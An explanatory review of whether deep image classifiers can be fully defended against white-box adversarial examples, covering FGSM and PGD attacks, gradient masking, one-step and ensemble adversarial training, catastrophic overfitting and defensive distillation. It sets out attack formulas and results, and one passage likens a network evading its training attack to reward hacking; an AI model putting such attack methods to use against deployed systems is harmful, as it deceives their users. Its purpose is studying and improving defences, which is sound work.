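# Can deep networks be completely defended against white-box adversarial examples?

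## What a complete defence against a white-box attacker would have to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration can be far too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that a neural network had recognised correctly and shifted its pixel values by roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with high confidence.

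Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers have broken most of them. The hardest attacker to defend against is a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its weights and how the defence works. In the mid-2010s nobody knew whether a deep network could be completely defended against such an attacker, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small perturbations as a largely unsolved problem.

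### How an image classifier works

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. An image classifier is a function from such a list to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep neural network processes the numbers through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer produces one score per class (the logits), and a formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

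To set the network's weights, the developer trains it on labelled images and measures its error with a loss function, L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for all the weights, x for the image and y for the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight changed. The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

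Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as easily as it computes the gradient with respect to the weights during training. The image gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for every number in the image. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the image in ways that increase the loss, until the network gets it wrong.

Most experiments use three public collections of images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square and stored as 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, each stored as 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger photographs, which the standard networks sort into 1,000 classes. Success on MNIST alone is weak evidence for a defence, because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white, so a classifier can remove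 many small changes by rounding each pixel to one or the other.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

People were deliberately fooling classifiers before deep learning. Goodfellow's timeline for a 2017 talk began with a 2004 paper on spam filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) described a gradient method that works on any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input. Each step moves the input in the direction that lowers the score for the correct class. If the altered input is then more than a fixed distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

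One test of the attack used a handwritten 3 and a simple linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. After enough steps, the classifier reliably labelled the altered digit a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. A second test used malicious PDF files and classifiers that counted keywords in each file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier.

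Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the deep networks that had recently become the best image classifiers. This was surprising because researchers had assumed that a network which does well on new photographs is at least stable near a photograph it already classifies correctly. To test this, the team picked an image x and a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change r, by Euclidean length, that made the network assign x + r to the wrong class while x + r remained a valid image. This problem is generally hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, classify a random selection of pictures all as "ostrich", using changes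 that were hard to see.

In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues made two comparisons that matter for later work. First, they compared adversarial changes with random noise. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The networks therefore tolerated disturbance fairly well in general but were very sensitive to it in particular directions. Second, they compared networks by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and training a network on each. Adversarial examples made against one network raised the other's error to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. But when they enlarged the changes by about 40% on average, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Because the two networks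 had no training images in common, it is hard to attribute these errors to the accidents of a single training run.

Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", has noted that the field never settled on a standard definition of it. Work on defences needs one, because without it nobody can tell whether a defence has failed.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the attacker has complete knowledge and the easiest goal, which is to cause any wrong answer. Assuming complete knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of security engineering that a defender should never rely on keeping a system's design secret. It also simplifies matters, because a network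 that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands every less informed attacker, though the reverse does not hold. The defender may still keep a small secret, as cryptographers do, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input would qualify, provided that the attacker knows their distribution.

The perturbation set contains the changes the attacker may make to the image, usually all changes δ whose size is at most ε in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, values are scaled from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ norm may not exceed 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full amount produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.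 An ℓ2 limit of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn one pixel from black to white, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Protection under one norm therefore does not automatically carry over to another.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation δ in the perturbation set. Because the set always includes δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

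### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is zero), so each value in the image moves by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within the ℓ∞ limit could raise it further. The method is crude and needs only one gradient computation per image, but it worked well. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a large change that still leaves the digits readable to people, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%.

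A loss surface that curves can defeat a single long step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π is the projection back into the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ limit, Π clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to a distance of exactly ε. Attackers usually run PGD from several random points in the set and keep the result that is worst for the network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD to train networks and also ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged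 that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist where gradient-based attacks would not find them, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

### Why imperceptible changes can add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also offered an explanation for FGSM's success that doesn't require a deep network. A linear classifier computes the score w · x, the sum of each input value times its weight, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker gets the largest increase by giving every δᵢ the size ε and the sign of its weight, so that each contribution raises the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε · m · n.

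For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. If every weight has size m = 0.1 and ε is 8/255, about 0.031, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 0.031 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. If the changes keep the same size but have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε · m · √n, about 0.17. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, random signs typically change those odds by about a fifth, while aligned signs multiply them by about 15,000. The two perturbations look equally faint, but their effects on the score differ by a factor of √n, which grows with image size.

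This argument explains the contrast with random noise that Szegedy and colleagues had found, and it shows that a classifier needs no unusual properties to have adversarial examples. It may not describe real deep networks, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks were less linear along FGSM directions than along random ones. The argument also does not imply that defence is impossible. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that a network with a hidden layer, given enough units, can represent functions that stay constant around each training image and still differ between images, which a linear classifier cannot do. It was still unknown whether any training procedure would find such a function.

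### Hiding the gradient

Removing the gradients that these attacks use is an obvious defence, but it fails. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain why with a thought experiment in their blog post *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*. In it, a classifier normally reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image slightly changes those figures, so an attacker can work out which changes favour "cat". If the same classifier reports only its top class, a tiny change leaves the answer at "airplane". The gradient is then zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image.

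But every image that the classifier took for a cat before, it still takes for a cat. The adversarial examples are where they were; the defender has removed only the signposts. This is gradient masking, a defence's effect of making gradients useless to the attacker while the adversarial examples remain. And the attacker has a good way to find them regardless, which is to train a separate model that does have gradients, make adversarial examples against that, and try them on the defended one. Such a transfer attack often succeeds, for the reason that Szegedy and colleagues had stumbled on: different networks trained on the same task tend to share their errors. (A white-box attacker would hardly need the detour in this particular case, since the probabilities are sitting inside the network for anyone with the weights to read.)

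Papernot, Jha and colleagues, who introduced the term gradient masking, had already carried out almost exactly this attack on commercial services in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning platforms, then used only the labels returned by 800 queries to train a substitute model. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the FGSM examples made against the substitute with ε = 0.3, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. The results show that an attacker can succeed without the target's gradients, but they are weak evidence about subtle attacks on photographs, because the perturbations were large and the task was MNIST.

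Biggio and colleagues encountered masking before it had a name. In their PDF experiments, neural networks looked much more secure than linear classifiers because the networks' scores were almost flat over large regions. For most malicious files, the gradient descent stalled after a few steps or never started. They then added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards the legitimate files in the data. This gave the descent a direction to follow, and the networks' apparent advantage shrank even though the networks themselves had not changed.

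### The question as it stood in February 2017

In *Breaking things is easy* (December 2016), Papernot and Goodfellow wrote that researchers knew many ways to attack machine-learning models and very few ways to defend them. They hoped this would improve within a year. In a post the following February, they asked whether attackers would always have the advantage. They wrote that nobody knew whether defence was "a theoretically hopeless endeavor" or whether the best strategy would favour the defender, as it does in cryptography, where, under reasonable assumptions, a sender can reliably transmit a message that an eavesdropper cannot decrypt.

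Their post gives reasons to take either possibility seriously. It is very hard to argue that a defence has ruled out every adversarial example, because each one is the solution to an optimisation problem that is neither linear nor convex, and mathematicians have few tools for describing the solutions to such problems. A classifier also has to behave well on every possible input, but training and testing cover only a minute fraction of them. The "no free lunch" theorem, the closest known impossibility result, did not apply. It holds that no learning algorithm beats any other on new data when one averages over all conceivable datasets, including those in which a tiny change to an image really does change its class. Research on adversarial examples assumes that such a change leaves the class the same. Differential privacy, a method of protecting the people whose data is in a training set, gave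 some grounds for hope because its guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### What "complete" can mean

A complete defence must ensure that no allowed perturbation works. Around a typical CIFAR-10 image, with each of the 3,072 values free to move up to 8 steps either way, there are 17 to the power of 3,072 possible pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits, and the defence has to hold on all of them. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is low over the entire perturbation set, no attack within that set can succeed, including future ones. With cross-entropy, any loss below 0.69 can count as low, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. A defence that has only withstood existing attacks may still fail against new ones, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires a strong defence to resist both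 existing and future attacks within its threat model.

The comparison with cryptography suggests a more modest goal, which allows adversarial examples to exist as long as no feasible computation can find them. In encryption, a lucky guess could reveal the key, but searching for it would take far too long. Mądry and colleagues proposed a similar goal of security against all attackers who use only gradients. A defence that met the cryptographic goal could reasonably be called complete, but it would depend on an assumption about what is hard to compute, and a white-box attacker can inspect every weight while looking for a shortcut.

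Protecting every image is out of reach because classifiers get even some unaltered images wrong. A sensible target is a robust accuracy close to clean accuracy on images from the same source as the test set. Ten thousand randomly drawn test images are enough to estimate robust accuracy to within about one percentage point, if one can determine whether each image is robust, but the estimate doesn't show whether any particular image outside the test set is robust. In their June 2017 post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot observe that no one can list in advance all the natural images around which a classifier ought to give a constant answer. Carlini and colleagues conclude that even a correct proof of robustness, if it covers only a list of specific images, guarantees less than a proof about a cryptographic algorithm.

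The definition must also require accuracy, because perfect stability is easy to achieve without it. A classifier that labels every image "frog" is immune to every perturbation in every norm, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10. Real defences also lose accuracy, though less drastically. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that no model had yet resisted adversarial perturbation while keeping the best accuracy on clean images, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, suspected that some tension between accuracy and resilience might be unavoidable.

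Users want a classifier that gives the same answer whenever the picture still shows the same thing. A perturbation set defined as a small ball in some norm is a convenient stand-in for that, but it leaves out many harmless changes. Turning a photograph by a few degrees, for example, can change thousands of pixel values by far more than 8/255, yet a person will still recognise what it shows. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded model "highly limited" but still think it worth solving because, they argue, a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. They also insist that an attack from outside the stated perturbation set, though it may reveal something useful, does not break a defence that was never claimed to cover it.

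The easiest version of the problem for a defender therefore fixes one norm and one ε, and requires robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy of the best undefended networks. If this is impossible, so is every more ambitious version. A defence that achieved it would still have to handle other norms and transformations such as rotations to be complete.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, because anyone can feed the altered image to the network and check the answer. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because the attacker may have searched badly. Goodfellow and Papernot compare this to software testing, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Testing gives only a lower bound on the number of failures, while security requires an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues give the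 example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Gradient attacks search far more effectively than random trials, but they can also miss adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues' PDF classifiers show how such an attack can stall where the classifier's score is flat.

When a paper reports 50% accuracy under attack, robust accuracy is at most 50%. An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it, so each new attack can lower the estimate but never raise it. Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, because an attack's default settings were tuned on older defences and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still finds methodological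 flaws in how researchers test the attacks themselves. Even careful attacks cannot give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, for each image counted, that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the classification. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are correctly classified and have such a proof.

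## Experiments with training on one-step adversarial examples, 2014 to 2017

Once researchers could compute adversarial examples, they tried to train networks to resist them. Some penalised a network for being sensitive to its input, and others added adversarial examples to the training data. By 2016, training on one-step attacks had made a network almost as accurate on ImageNet photographs altered by those attacks as on clean ones. But an attacker who took twenty small steps instead of one could still fool the same network nearly every time.

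### Contractive networks

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first trained an autoencoder network to turn altered MNIST digits back into the originals, and placed it in front of a classifier. It removed at least 90% of the errors that existing adversarial examples caused. But an attacker can compute gradients through the autoencoder and classifier together, as if they were one network. For a convolutional classifier, new adversarial examples against the combination needed an average distortion of only 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone.

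They concluded that the training itself had to change. Their contractive network adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L(θ, x, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, h₀ is the image, and λⱼ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly, so the penalty pushes every layer, and indirectly the whole network, towards nearly constant outputs around each training image.

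The gain was modest. Across four networks, the average distortion an attacker needed rose by 8% to 27%, while error on clean digits rose by at most half a percentage point. The attack had no fixed size limit, and it still succeeded on every image. Gu and Rigazio expected this because they considered adversarial examples unavoidable and aimed only to make them more noticeable. Random noise did almost as well as the penalty. In one network, adding noise to every layer during training raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, while the penalty raised it to 0.102.

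### Mixing FGSM images into MNIST training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but each one took them a lengthy optimisation. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples against the current weights at every training step. They minimised a mixed loss:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

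The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. They set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. They didn't try other values because they found that this first guess worked well enough.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training lowered the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, and on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, which overfitted and got 1.14% of clean images wrong without adversarial training, averaged 0.78% with it over five training runs. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained two networks on digits with random noise of the same size. These still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, so the protection came from the direction of the perturbations and not just their size.

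This was a large improvement against a single attack, the one used in training. Even against that attack, the remaining error was more than twenty times the clean error, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 81.4%. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) later got a lower error rate on MNIST without any adversarial training. They rounded every pixel to black or white before an ordinary network classified the image, and measured at most 11.4% error under an iterative attack.

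In 2014, FGSM examples made on the original, undefended network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made on that network itself. An attacker using the target's own gradients should do better than one using another network's. The gap was under two percentage points and could easily have been noise, but a much larger one later appeared on ImageNet.

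### The same method on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to Inception v3, a large classifier developed at Google. They trained it on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave these less weight in the loss than the clean ones. They drew a new ε at random for each adversarial image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that ε.

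Kurakin and colleagues' main attack was a variant of FGSM that changes the image in one step of size ε towards the class the network considers least likely. The iterative version takes up to 20 steps, each changing pixel values by one unit. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack, as they reported it.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
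| One step | Clean images only | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step | With one-step examples | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | Clean images only | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative | With one-step examples | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The defence looked nearly complete against one-step attacks. Accuracy on one-step adversarial examples hardly depended on ε and came within about four points of accuracy on clean images. The defence reduced clean accuracy only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Against an iterative attack that moves the image towards an unlikely class, the defence raised accuracy by a few points at ε = 2 and by less than one point at ε = 16. Against a second iterative attack, which moves the image away from the correct class, the defended network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one at every ε.

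Kurakin and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. Making the network wider brought its accuracy under one-step attacks close to its clean accuracy, but no network they could train came near that under iterative attacks. They also trained on iterative examples, which was expensive, cost a significant amount of clean accuracy and produced no robustness. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. (Training with many-step attacks did soon work on smaller images, and a later section covers it.)

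They were somewhat reassured that iterative examples transferred poorly. Iterative examples aimed at the least likely class that fooled one copy of Inception v3 fooled a second copy only 13% to 15% of the time, compared with 56% to 58% for FGSM examples. An attacker without the weights would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the defended network seemed to withstand. This would have been a useful partial defence, though not against a white-box attacker. Tramèr and colleagues soon found that it was weaker than it seemed.

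### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM itself, the attack oddly raised its accuracy, from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. The pattern is also simple and predictable, so a network trained on enough of these images can learn to recognise the label from it. This does not help against a real attacker, who has no reason to add a pattern that reveals the label. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not need the correct label, so they preferred the step towards the least likely class. They also checked the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few to explain its improvement.

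The explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported the same effect in networks whose training attack never used the correct label, and traced it to the gradients. In a certain range of small ε, the gradients at the clean and attacked images pointed in slightly opposite directions, so a step meant to raise the loss could lower it. This account does not require the network to read a hidden label.

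When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks overfitted to those examples and showed no robustness to PGD. The method was more reasonable with a smaller ε, because the loss was often close to linear over such short distances and FGSM found nearly the same examples as PGD.

### How a network can defeat the attack without becoming robust

Tramèr and colleagues worked out why one-step training allows this. For any network and any image,

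L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≤ max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ in the perturbation set.

One-step training lowers the loss on FGSM examples, but robustness requires the maximum loss over the whole perturbation set to be low. A network can satisfy the training objective by having a low loss over the whole set, as the developer wants. It can also satisfy it with a loss surface on which FGSM produces harmless perturbations, while other perturbations in the set still cause a high loss. Tramèr and colleagues compared the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

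Suppose the input has only one dimension and the loss rises steadily from left to right across the permitted range, with the clean image in the middle. FGSM measures the slope at the middle and moves to the right-hand end, where the loss is highest. If a tiny kink reverses the slope at the middle, FGSM moves to the left-hand end instead, where the loss is lowest. The worst point is still at the right-hand end, and the loss there is as high as before.

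To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues compared the one-step attack with a strong iterative one on 1,000 test images. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on a normally trained Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained network from Kurakin and colleagues. A flat classifier score would have made the gradients vanish, but they were larger on average in the defended network (0.17 compared with 0.10). They pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attacker.

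It is less obvious how training produces such a surface. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will respond to a change in the weights. The procedure therefore does not directly reward weakening the attack, but the attack still became weaker.

### A random step before the gradient

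If the kink is small, an attacker can get around it by moving away from the clean image before measuring the slope. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a random-step version of FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)
x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′L(θ, x′, y))

The attack still needs only one gradient. With α = ε/2, each pixel value first moves up or down at random by half the allowance, then moves by the other half in the direction given by the gradient. If the two directions are unrelated, about half the values return to their starting point. On a perfectly linear loss, the random step would clearly waste some of the attacker's allowance.

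On ImageNet, taking a random step before the gradient step made the attack much stronger. Against the defended Inception v3, with ε = 16/256, a single gradient step towards the least likely class gave an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 22.0% on clean images. With a random step first, the error rate was 64.8%. Two gradient steps gave only 58.3%, so the gradient was a worse direction for the first step than a random one. (Against a second defended network, Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps did better than the random start, so the damage to the gradients varied.) The random step also helped against undefended networks, but far less. It raised the error rate of the ordinary Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%.

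Transfer attacks exposed the same weakness without using the defended network's gradients. One-step examples made on an undefended Inception v4 gave the defended Inception v3 an error rate of 36.3%, ten points higher than examples made on the defended network itself. The same transferred examples gave the undefended Inception v3 an error rate of 43.8%. Most of the apparent protection came from making the attack less effective, since adversarial training cut the error by 43 points when each network was tested on its own one-step examples, but by only 7.5 points when both were tested on the transferred examples.

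Another sign of this was that one-step examples made on the defended network were weaker than usual even against networks with no defence.

### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

The problem arises because the network being trained also determines the adversarial examples it trains on. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues took some of those examples from other networks, which they had already trained and kept fixed, so changes to the new network's weights could not weaken them. For each batch, they chose at random whether to attack the current network or one of the fixed ones.

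The table shows their error rates for Inception v3 at ε = 16/256. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of the attacks they transferred from three networks not used in training.

| Training | Clean | One step | Random step first | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| With its own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 40.8% |
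| Also with examples from two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | similar to 64.8% | 34.0% |
| Also with examples from three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | similar to 64.8% | 33.4% |

The method made networks more robust to transfer attacks, as intended. It also removed much of the distortion in the gradients. One step now achieved 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, close to the figure for an undefended network. The error on plain one-step attacks rose because these attacks had become effective again and because the networks had trained on fewer examples of them.

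The repair did not meaningfully help against white-box attackers, as error rates under iterative attacks and the random-step attack stayed similar to those of the earlier defended network. Mądry and colleagues also judged the method ineffective in the white-box setting, because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks. Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound on error against future attackers, but it applies only to those not much stronger, on average, than the attacks from the fixed networks, which excludes white-box attackers.

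In a public competition in 2017, an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. Tramèr and colleagues then released its weights, so later entrants could attack it directly. The eventual winner, which used a denoising method, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some of the attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released network.

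### Can one-step training be rescued?

Tramèr and colleagues tested one possible fix, randomising the training attack, on MNIST. Their network classified more than 90% of images correctly under the random-step attack it had trained on, but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got much better results with a different random start. They began each training perturbation at a uniformly random point in the perturbation set, then took one step slightly longer than ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their network had 46.06% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Training on seven-step PGD instead gave 50.69% but took more than five times as long. So training on a one-step attack can make a network resist a many-step one, but success depends on the starting point and step size. When they started from the clean image, or lengthened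 the step to 2ε, accuracy under PGD was 0.00%.

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argued that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. At larger ε, the random start no longer prevented the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start could also just delay the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. Later fixes, which *SORA* (2026) reviews, adjust the step size for each image or reuse perturbations from earlier in training.

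The problem persisted in November 2026. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every few batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the data, while accuracy on clean images rose. Moving the weights in a straight line from a robust state to the collapsed state changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed over two thirds of the robustness. A possible answer to the puzzle about the sign function is that the weights can drift towards a surface that misleads the attack because almost nothing pulls them back, even if training does not push them there.

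Pan keeps a running average of the weights and returns to it whenever robustness drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented the collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the best result for a fast method. The method requires running ten-step PGD on held-out images after every pass, because success against the training attack is no evidence of robustness to a stronger one. Three-step PGD would not be enough, because accuracy under it rose to 86% during the collapse, which would have looked like an improvement.

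## Defensive distillation and the attack that defeated it

One-step adversarial training failed against attackers who took several steps. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a different defence, defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Defensive distillation stopped a many-step attack almost completely, barely changed clean accuracy and needed no adversarial examples during training. An OpenAI post on adversarial examples listed it and adversarial training as the only two methods that had so far provided a significant defence. But it worked by making the attacker's gradients round to zero, and an attacker who knew this could recover them by dividing by a constant.

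### Training a network on another network's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigned to each image, because these contain more information than the correct label alone. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", which shows that the two digits can look alike. Papernot and colleagues wanted to make a network more resilient rather than smaller, so they kept both networks the same size.

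Their method modifies the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ(x) is the logit of class i for image x, the probability of that class is

Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ(x)/T)

where the sum runs over all classes. T is called the temperature, and ordinary networks use T = 1. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 50.5% and 49.5% at T = 100. The procedure has four steps:

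1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with a high T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same T and record its probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture, the distilled network, on the soft labels, again at the same T.
4. Discard the teacher and use the distilled network with T = 1.

### Why Papernot and colleagues expected a smoother network

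Attackers exploit large gradients, so Papernot and colleagues wanted a network whose output changed little when an image changed slightly. They argued that ordinary labels push a network to put all its probability on one class, even for an image that has features of two classes. Soft labels remove that pressure and should keep the network from fitting individual training images too closely.

They also differentiated the softmax. The effect of input value xⱼ on the probability of class i is

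∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ/T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For fixed logits, a higher temperature T makes this derivative smaller. T returns to 1 when the network is in use, but they expected the weights to keep the low sensitivity acquired in training. They presented this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

They acknowledged that, in theory, the distilled network minimises its loss by copying the teacher exactly, so ideal training would produce the same network again. They attributed the better behaviour they observed to real training only approximating the ideal.

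### The reported results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had developed earlier. JSMA is a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker chooses which wrong class the network should output. It uses the network's derivatives to find the input values that most help the target class, sets them to an extreme value, and repeats this until it succeeds or has changed 112 values. The researchers took 100 images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

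| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Training the distilled network on soft labels (the teacher's probabilities) at the ordinary temperature, T = 1, gave almost no protection, because the attack succeeded about as often as it did on an undefended network.

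Distillation reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.37 percentage points at any temperature. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

They also estimated how many pixels an attacker had to change to reach the easiest of the nine target classes for each image. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to about 14%. However, JSMA stopped after changing 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST image, so the new figure probably reflects the attack's limit more than the network's robustness.

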